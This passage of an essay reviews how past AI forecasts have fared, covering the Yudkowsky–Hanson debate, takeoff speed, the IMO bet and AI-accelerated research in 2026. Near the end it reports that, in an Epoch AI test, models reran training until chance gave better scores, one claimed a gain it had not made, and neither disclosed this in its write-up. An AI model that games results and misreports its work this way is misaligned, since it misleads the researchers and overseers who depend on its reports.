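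For comparison with the 6 percent left for AGI, the author gave a 10 percent chance that somebody would prove P ≠ NP by 2030, which would settle one of the hardest open questions in computer science, whether some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. The author gave only a 3 percent chance that a language model would write a *New York Times* bestseller without much help. A reader found it odd that this was lower than the figure for AGI, since an AGI could presumably write a bestseller. The author's 90 percent forecast that computers would reliably beat people on narrow language tests soon came true. In early 2021, language models passed the human score on the test the author had given as an example.

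Others in the thread were just as doubtful about AGI. One gave a 98 percent chance against AGI and superintelligence. Another gave a 95 percent chance against superintelligence by 2030 and predicted an "AI Autumn", in which progress over the next few decades would probably not match the spectacular progress of recent years. GPT-3 appeared a few months later. The 2030 forecast may well turn out right, even though the view of progress behind it was wrong.

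### Alexander's five-year forecasts

In *Five More Years*, Alexander (2018) avoided defining AGI by predicting smaller events. He gave probabilities for 15 February 2023, which makes his forecasts much easier to score.

| Event | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People can hail a self-driving car in at least one US city | 80% | Yes |
| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | No |
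| Self-driving trucks replace at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | No |
| People can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | No |
| AI beats a top human player at the video game StarCraft | 70% | Yes |

All five events turned out the way he thought more likely. Given his probabilities, he should have expected about 3.8 to do so, so he was if anything slightly too cautious. Five related events are too few to show much more, but they do suggest that a well-informed outsider could forecast particular uses of AI quite well over five years.

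Alexander did worse at predicting how people would react. He expected AI to achieve spectacular things, but he thought nobody would admit that they meant anything broader. If AI could produce images and even stories on request, he predicted, everyone would agree that this was totally different from real art or storytelling. He thought nothing before 2023 would change anyone's mind. AI could do both by the deadline, and many people did dismiss the results. But Gwern and others had been arguing since 2020 that language models were a step towards general intelligence, and ChatGPT brought that argument to a huge audience eleven weeks before the deadline. Alexander had also given himself an 80 percent chance of completely missing the most important trend of the period.

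### The dates against AI in late 2026

By December 2026 AI had passed some of the thresholds in these polls but not others. The people surveyed at the 2009 AGI conference gave 2040 as their median date for passing the Turing test. Some people take the test to mean holding an ordinary conversation, which ChatGPT could do in 2022, but a long interrogation by experts who know what to look for is much harder.

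Kruel's threshold is the closest to the usual meaning of AGI, and it is less clear whether AI has reached it. AI has already done more in mathematics than most people can, and AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Science is harder to judge. Kruel allowed for uneven abilities, so AI has arguably met his threshold, but people who expect a scientist to choose good problems and design experiments could reasonably disagree. Either way, his interviewees' median of 2035 looks more likely to be too late than too early.

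AI has clearly not met the 2020 thread's definition of AGI, which requires doing nearly every valuable task more cheaply than a person. It falls short especially in physical work, and people remain heavily involved even in programming. With three years left, the forecast of a 94 percent chance against AGI by 2030 has held so far, as has the same forecaster's prediction that P versus NP would remain open.

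The LessWrong medians of 2067 and 2080 are for the singularity, a still later event. If it requires superintelligence that transforms the world, those dates could still be right. But human-level AI has come, or nearly come, much sooner than most people who gave those dates probably imagined. In 2011 three-quarters of those who answered put the singularity in 2050 or later, which is hard to reconcile with AGI in the 2020s unless the singularity comes very long after AGI.

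## What capable AI was expected to be made from

The polls and New Year threads were about when capable AI would arrive, and seldom about what it would be made from. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the second question at length in 2008, and readers can now check many of their claims. Yudkowsky later said he had come off better than Hanson. The LessWrong author 1a3orn (2023), in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, gave Hanson a small edge, but thought someone who put great weight on Cyc might call it a draw.

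In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn tried to avoid picking convenient quotations by using only the ebook of the debate, which covers 2008 to 2013, and only claims on which strong evidence had since appeared. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether later events would have surprised Yudkowsky's followers or Hanson's more. This is a sensible test, but one person chose and worded the claims, after skimming the parts of the ebook that seemed irrelevant. In the comments, a reader who had only skimmed the review suspected that Hanson would not accept 1a3orn's reading of his predictions.

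### Hand-coded knowledge and brain emulation

Predictions about Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, are the easiest to assess. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import it if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. He also predicted that AI able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Instead, large language models learned from ordinary writing, and their developers didn't need Cyc. Yudkowsky had given Cyc almost no chance, and by 2011 Hanson acknowledged that it might contain too little information or store it in the wrong format.

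Anyone who believed Hanson in 2008 would have found the next fifteen years far more surprising than anyone who believed Yudkowsky would have. Cyc still has customers, though, and its makers advertise that people can check how it reached a conclusion, which is hard to do with a neural network. A determined supporter could say that it may yet succeed.

Yudkowsky was also right to expect AI before whole brain emulation. AI agents now do a good deal of skilled programming, and nobody has emulated a human brain. This is weaker evidence for his view than Cyc, because Hanson thought emulation only slightly more likely to come first. If Hanson gave AI a 45 percent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 90 percent, AI coming first would only double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Hanson's range of dates for emulation doesn't begin until 2028, so his larger mistake was expecting slow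 progress in AI.

### Sharing between systems

Hanson predicted better than Yudkowsky whether AI systems could use what other systems had learned. Given the variety of designs at AGI conferences, Yudkowsky found it very hard to imagine any two of them trading knowledge. He thought it would be difficult even for two AIs with the same design, because if each formed its own concept of an apple on first seeing one, their later thoughts about apples would in effect be in different languages. He expected the problem to get worse as AIs became more sophisticated, perhaps until after takeoff. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other industries, and sharing to become easier.

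Designs did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on one kind, the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers now routinely take a network trained on a large collection of images or text and adapt it to a new job. They can extend a language model to handle pictures without great difficulty. They can also merge two image generators by averaging the numbers inside them, if both were adapted from the same original.

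Two networks trained separately from different random starting points usually can't be merged by simple averaging, even if they have the same design and saw the same data. This is close to Yudkowsky's apple example, so he had identified a real difficulty. Developers mostly avoid this difficulty by starting from a shared model. People also do most of the exchanging, whereas Yudkowsky and Hanson had been discussing trade between AIs.

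For the same reason, Yudkowsky expected improvements in method to stay within the project that made them. He thought an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. He expected this only if projects remained as incompatible as they were in 2008, and they have since become more compatible. A better Transformer can help with speech, images and text. 1a3orn points out that many people who worry about AI want researchers to work in secret because others can build on published work so easily.

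Companies have become more secretive, mainly for commercial reasons. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has not published which new algorithms its recent models use or how much each one contributes. Hanson was right that one project's improvements would work in another's systems, but a rival can only use them if it can find out what they are.

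### A mind on a desktop computer

Yudkowsky thought that algorithms, the methods a program uses, mattered much more than compute. He gave a "rough estimate" that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. He thought a substantially smaller machine would be enough if a superintelligence designed the program.

Kurzweil's formula gives an idea of how bold this was. It estimates that $1,000 bought about 270 million calculations per second in 1996 and about 300 billion in 2008. Even Moravec's low estimate for the brain is nearly 400,000 times the 1996 figure and about 300 times the 2008 one. Yudkowsky thought Moravec and Kurzweil were wrong that AI needed as much computing power as a brain.

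Hanson wrote less about compute, but in 2011 he argued that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". He credited new designs with only a small part of recent successes. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He thought it had won by combining many small contributions.

The ImageNet result, a year later, fits his description well. Neural networks were decades old, but the Toronto team wrote its program to run on graphics chips, which let it train, in about a week, a much larger network than would otherwise have been practical. According to 1a3orn, the compute researchers used for training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020. Those 16 doublings amount to about 65,000-fold growth. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 calculations, which would take a 2008 desktop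 about 30,000 years.

Yudkowsky's estimate could still be right, because it described how little hardware the best possible program would need, and large language models may be very far from the best possible program. He has since attributed the reliance on huge compute to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to any basic fact about computers. He may be right, and nobody has an experiment that would settle it. But in 2013 he also expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", which poorly predicted the AI that people went on to build. By 2023 he was calling for international limits on large clusters of AI chips, which would make little sense if he still thought hardware hardly mattered.

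### How much algorithms contribute now

The evidence from the past few years is kinder to Yudkowsky. Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, *C*. They then assumed that

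*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the compute used in training, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* rises as methods improve. To estimate *k*, they compared models within each of three generations of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. The models in a generation share the same methods and differ in compute. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

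e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The three generations gave very different values of *k*, so the range runs from no improvement at all to 50-fold a year.

By the same figures, slightly more than half of the total progress seems to have come from algorithms. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units with no extra compute. The low and high estimates for algorithms are 0.1 and 0.5 units, so their share could be anything from under a fifth to about nine-tenths.

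MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It includes improvements made after the first stage of training and measures how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing capability. An earlier study of 2012 to 2023, which looked only at the first stage, found about a threefold gain a year. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't by themselves show that progress sped up twentyfold.

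In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the recent growth in capabilities came mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

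Kaplan's figures for three older models show one way this can happen. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Kaplan used them to illustrate how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning, now a later stage of training. Anthropic did not test all the models on the index under the same conditions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

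The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit of 10^26 operations includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. Another user replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, not all of them, so its largest may have used more.

Compute was still important. A training run of 10^26 operations, about 300 times the size of GPT-3's, would take a 2008 desktop about 10 million years. Once companies have machines on that scale, better methods can provide most of the further gains, but they still need those machines to run.

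Many of the methods also work well only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network for each input. It might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many real improvements have followed this pattern. The most important example is the Transformer, whose advantage over the networks it replaced grows with scale, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains. Someone who had thought of the Transformer in 2008 and tested it on a desktop computer might have seen little reason to keep it.

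Researchers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

In this model, ten times as much labour speeds up progress only 3.5-fold if compute stays the same, but tenfold if compute also increases tenfold. The exponents are one person's estimates, but it is hard to dispute that extra labour helps less without extra compute. 自由時報 reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also says compute remains important for research.

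Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms therefore looks better in 2026 than it did in 2020, but his picture of a small team with a few deep insights and modest hardware does not. The algorithms behind recent progress come mostly from large companies that run many experiments on very large computers.

### Whether AI needs human knowledge

Hanson thought AI would need much of what humanity has learned, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky believed he had been proved right. The program's predecessor had begun by studying human games of Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself and became the stronger player after only days of training.

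Yudkowsky pointed out that people had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries and taught it to children from an early age, and that DeepMind had discarded all of it and produced a better player. He understood Hanson to be saying that this kind of accumulated knowledge would prevent AI from gaining abilities rapidly. He accepted that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, but noted that humans had still taken centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

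Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence. He had always accepted that a narrow tool might improve quickly without much human content, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. His reply is fair, because Go has exact rules, both players see the whole board, and the program finds out for certain who won. A program can play millions of games at no risk, but it can't practise running a company or treating patients in the same way. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game where much of the map is hidden, did start from records of human games.

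Large language models are better evidence because their abilities are far more general. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and 1a3orn describes how carefully they choose the mixture, such as whether 5 or 15 percent of it should be computer code. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, lists 18 authors for work on data, more than it lists for work on the network's design.

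In 2023 1a3orn was unsure whether language models would matter more for general intelligence than systems like AlphaGo Zero, so did not pick a winner. As of the end of 2026, the most capable general systems all build on language models, which strengthens Hanson's case. These systems learn first from human writing, but a good part of their ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which they learn from their own attempts, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

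Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn from the internet, and objected to the idea that people had to enter the knowledge by hand. Not every fact a language model learns from text is therefore evidence against him. Hanson was right that AI would need a great deal of human knowledge, but a general learner could absorb it unaided, as Yudkowsky had argued.

### Whether one simple network could do many things

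Yudkowsky also counts GPT-3 as a success for his side of the argument with Hanson. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected developers to train AI separately for many specific subjects. Yudkowsky recalled replying that humans design cars without having a part of the brain for designing cars. In his account, GPT-3 was simpler in design and generalised more widely than even he had argued.

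GPT-3 is mostly one large Transformer, and it could attempt many tasks without being trained for each one. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky predicted this. 1a3orn searched the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere or in other words, but he can't get full credit for the prediction unless someone can find it.

In the closest passage 1a3orn found, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could beat people at chess in a narrow, inhuman way, but that an AI that did biology research about as well as people would need a whole mind, one that could also learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could do biology research but not learn other jobs to an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. This has held up fairly well, since the AI systems that now help with research are general models that can also write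 programs and discuss history. But the passage doesn't predict GPT-3's design, because a mind can be broad without being simple.

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights would be enough to build a mind. 1a3orn doubts that this implies a simple design, since rocket flight depends on a few basic insights and rockets are still complicated. 1a3orn thinks Hanson was right about how much separate work AI progress takes, and cites a comment by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes.

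A commenter disagreed, arguing that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 needed zero to two new insights. He thought the first system to reach a new level is often full of awkward fixes, most of which later developers find they can remove. He was willing to bet that a very simple program would match GPT-4 within two or three years. That bet and both men's forecasts about insights would be hard to settle, because people can count the same improvement as one insight or as dozens of details.

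The strongest objection to 1a3orn's verdict is that Hanson's view would not have led anyone to expect a system like GPT. Another commenter found a passage in which Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that someone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematically inspired design. Companies train language models in much this way. They select and clean the text and add later stages of training, but the core of the method is a general learning procedure and a vast amount of data. Hanson had also expected an AI to need many specialised parts.

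This seems to me a bigger miss than the one on Cyc, because it concerns the method that worked.

1a3orn did not score it separately, and adding it to the list could reasonably put Yudkowsky level with Hanson or slightly ahead. Hanson's broader expectation, that AI would depend on large amounts of human content and computing power, still fits language models well.

### Whether AI would grasp what people want

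The early writers also expected that giving an AI the right goals would be hard. Many assumed somebody would have to supply a "utility function", a formula that scores every possible outcome by how good it is. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) described an imaginary device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the device can satisfy the wish by hurling her out. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things nobody would think to list.

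Critics have said that language models proved this worry wrong, because they understand ordinary requests perfectly well. Matthew Barnett argued more carefully, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had expected two separate difficulties: specifying human values in a form that people could inspect and use, and making an AI care about them. He thought GPT-4 had made the first look much easier than they expected. He did not claim they had believed that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

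Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4's answers about whether an outcome was good or bad were about as sensible as an ordinary person's, and that it generally did what people meant, not just what they literally said. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares, who used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail so dramatically at a task like that.

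In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his story saying that it concerned how much information has to go into what an AI wants, and rejecting the reading that it was about what an AI could understand. MIRI's usual summary was that the genie knows but doesn't care. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so training tends to correct those beliefs. Nothing corrects an AI's goals in the same way, and an AI can predict human preferences accurately while pursuing something else.

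The reply rebuts the cruder critics but only part of Barnett's argument, which depends on timing. Both sides agree that a superintelligence would know what people value, but they disagree about whether the early writers expected a weaker and safer AI to provide that knowledge first, while people could still use it. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky answered "Well said". Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach GPT-3's or GPT-4's command of language before it could match people in general scientific ability.

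Barnett's case is therefore strong on the order in which abilities arrived. But GPT-4's sensible answers are, as he accepted, weak evidence about whether an AI will care about the values it can describe, because an AI with quite different goals could give the same answers.

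## How fast the takeoff has been

People who expected a sudden takeoff usually believed that AI would go from nearly useless to overwhelmingly powerful within days or weeks, that it would speed up its own development, and that the economy would show little sign of this until the end. Any one of these beliefs could be right while the others were wrong, and the evidence since 2020 is very uneven.

### Six years of useful systems

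In 2008 Yudkowsky described a jump in AI ability that would take "weeks or hours". Scott Alexander later illustrated a hard takeoff with a hypothetical AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that has been open since 1859, and started building a ring around the sun.

Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By then GPT-3 was more than six years old and ChatGPT was almost four. Companies had released successive generations of increasingly capable models, and none had come close to overpowering humanity. This is strong evidence against the original claim that AI would go from the intelligence of a cow to that of a genius too quickly for anyone to build a business on the stages in between.

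METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of the pace. It times people on a large set of tasks, then works out the length of task that the leading models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length was doubling every four months in the original version of the plot, and some abilities have continued to improve exponentially. At that rate, the leading models would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week in about 21 months. This is very fast for a technology but far slower than anything Alexander had in mind.

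### The jump in mathematics

Steady progress on one measure can produce abrupt results on another, as happened in mathematics in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

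By AI Impacts' measure, this jump skipped more than thirty years of progress. Anyone who had followed only the number of solved problems would have had almost no warning, though there was some in AI's results in school mathematics contests, where models had reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold in 2025.

Christiano had faced a similar case in 2021, when he and Yudkowsky argued about Go in a text chat. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano settled on an estimate of about ten. He thought such jumps happened mostly in fields where few people had been trying, and that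 they would become rarer as AI turned into a large industry. This explains Go quite well, but it fits mathematics in 2026 less well, because AI companies had been training models on mathematics for some time and the industry was already enormous.

The jump hasn't spread to everything else. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A sudden takeoff would need these kinds of abilities, because an AI that improves itself has to decide which research is worth doing.

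### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2021

The chat about Go was part of a long exchange in late 2021 that also included Ajeya Cotra. The exchange made the disagreement clearer than the 2008 debate had.

Christiano suggested asking how long a given AI would need to reach superintelligence if it worked alone. He and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that could do it in two hours would surely come after one that needed two years. They disagreed about whether the slower AI would come more than two years earlier. Christiano expected the time to shorten steadily, perhaps by half each year. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 would never get there, however long it ran. As Cotra put it, both expected the time to drop from infinity to a finite number at some point, but Yudkowsky expected a small number and Christiano a large one.

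Christiano also described the fastest takeoff he found plausible. AI's output might double once a year while people did the research, then in six months after AI took over, then in three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after AI took over would fit into a single year, so even a "gradual" takeoff could end in something close to an explosion. He considered this version unlikely, partly because he expected people and AI together to do better than AI alone for some time.

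Much of the rest of the debate, as summarized in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, was an exchange of analogies. Yudkowsky offered Bitcoin, because a year before it appeared, no cryptocurrency had used 95 percent of its ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions. Christiano offered computers, ships and chess programs. Yudkowsky also argued that human-level generality wouldn't necessarily arrive gradually just because researchers were trying to make AI general, which evolution never tried with chimpanzees. Alexander, who wrote the summary, was convinced that the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight.

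Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect the salaries, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until after the dangerous period. He was willing to bet on growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

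### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement with a deadline. They differed on how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before that year's contest and work within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

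Yudkowsky had noticed that an existing public challenge also required the developers to release the AI's code before the contest. He didn't want to lose over a requirement like that, so he forecast only that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. The terms defined this as problem 6, but used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

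Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only their credit as forecasters. If an AI won gold, the odds in favour of Yudkowsky would double, because his 16 percent was twice Christiano's 8 percent. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. One reader thought doubling the odds was far too much, because neither forecaster had spent long on the question, and Christiano largely agreed with the reader's suggestion of a change closer to 5 percent.

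In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Three former medallists graded each proof. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* explains that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced its own gold a few days later. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet. Christiano's 4 percent forecast for the hardest problem held up, because neither AI solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest under the terms.

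The win is weaker evidence about takeoff than about how easily people underestimate AI. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, implying he thought a gold was 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if one wasn't. But he had also written that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it was weak evidence about progress in crowded fields because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer.

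The medal didn't come without warning either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that in May 2025 Google had announced a model that could solve a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad, and that older models were close to doing so. Yudkowsky was right to give a gold a higher probability than Christiano did, but AI reached it in visible steps.

### Who looked better by 2025

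Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, took part in a 2025 LessWrong discussion about how well the old forecasts had aged. A quick verdict from the discussion, based on rereading part of the 2021 exchange, was that Christiano looked mildly better. He had expected more revenue, investment and impact before AGI, and had expected AI to improve more smoothly at programming. The Olympiad bet counted in Yudkowsky's favor, and Christiano seemed to have been wrong in an aside about the chip company Nvidia. The verdict was tentative because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

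One reply was that it was too soon to call the early expectations a big mistake. Until December 2024 the best language models could barely reason, and eight months later two systems had won gold. If AI went beyond human understanding within another couple of years, the whole transition would look fast. Others answered that a few years was still much slower than what people at MIRI had described. Someone who had worked there remembered the claim as being that AI would go from doing almost no intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months, and thought many of MIRI's other predictions depended on it.

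The second group has the stronger argument. Yudkowsky allowed in 2013 that a takeoff could take years, but the plans people made at the time assumed a much shorter one.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The belief that AI would speed up its own development has held up better, although the companies and their outside testers disagree about how large the speedup has been.

Anthropic reports the largest changes. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In its August risk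 report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

These figures are compatible because speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. If Claude's 26 percent of the work took no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, the whole would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code. Claude also helps with work that people lead, though, so its share of projects is only a rough guide to the speed-up.

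METR then examined the question from inside the company. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He adds that one METR employee thought Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and that another researcher had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

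Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at a model called Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

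A smaller METR experiment is easier to interpret. Researchers gave people eight working hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, which had a clear measure of success, and such tasks suit AI.

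Google DeepMind gave two quite different accounts within two months. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

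On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

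The two accounts may both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could do a growing share of the work while progress only holds steady. The situation may also have changed after the October report. But the four models differ in how they balance speed and depth, so they don't amount to four successive gains in capability, and a company's chief has reasons to make its methods sound impressive. The October report was more specific and deserves more weight.

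The clearest evidence that AI can't yet do this research alone comes from Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two AI models had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model got 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access.

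On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusted for time, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and neither model's write-up was open about this. Newer models had probably read the paper during training but still failed to match its result.

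The Epoch AI test shows that people still supplied much of the judgement in the autumn of 2026. It doesn't refute METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, because an AI can save a person a lot of time even if that person has to check every result. The test's finding fits Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. But Yudkowsky had also expected people to do most of the work at first, so the finding doesn't count much against his view.

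### Christiano's growth test

The economy has not come near the growth that Christiano expected before an explosion. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). At that pace, output would take about 16 years to double, while Christiano's test requires it to double in four. His test also applies to the whole world economy, which usually grows more slowly than 4.3 percent.

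Even the 4.3 percent figure is weak evidence of what AI can do, because part of it came from businesses building data centres and buying chips, which counts as output whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour worked was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

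AI companies themselves are growing much faster. Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in July, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. Willison (2026) cites these figures from the *Financial Times* in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Anthropic's commitments to future spending, mostly on computing, had reached about $895 billion by November, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Epoch AI, in *An update on AI's most important number*, describes revenue as roughly tripling each year and calls the further acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing", but expects growth to slow eventually as the market matures.

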